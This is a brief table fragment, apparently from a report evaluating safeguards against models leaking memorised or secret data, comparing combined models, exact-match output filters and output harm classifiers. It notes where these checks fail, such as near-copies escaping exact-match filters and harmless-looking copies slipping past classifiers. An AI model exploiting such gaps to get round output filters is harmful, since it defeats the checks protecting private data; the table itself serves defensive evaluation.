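| Two combined models | Recovery of secret numbers fell from 73% to below 0.1%; fine-tuning data only | No measurement; inherited abilities remain |
| Exact-match output filter | Blocks exact copies; near-copies escape | No effect on newly written text |
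| Harm classifier on output | Misses harmless-looking copies | Makes bypasses harder, but does not stop them all |
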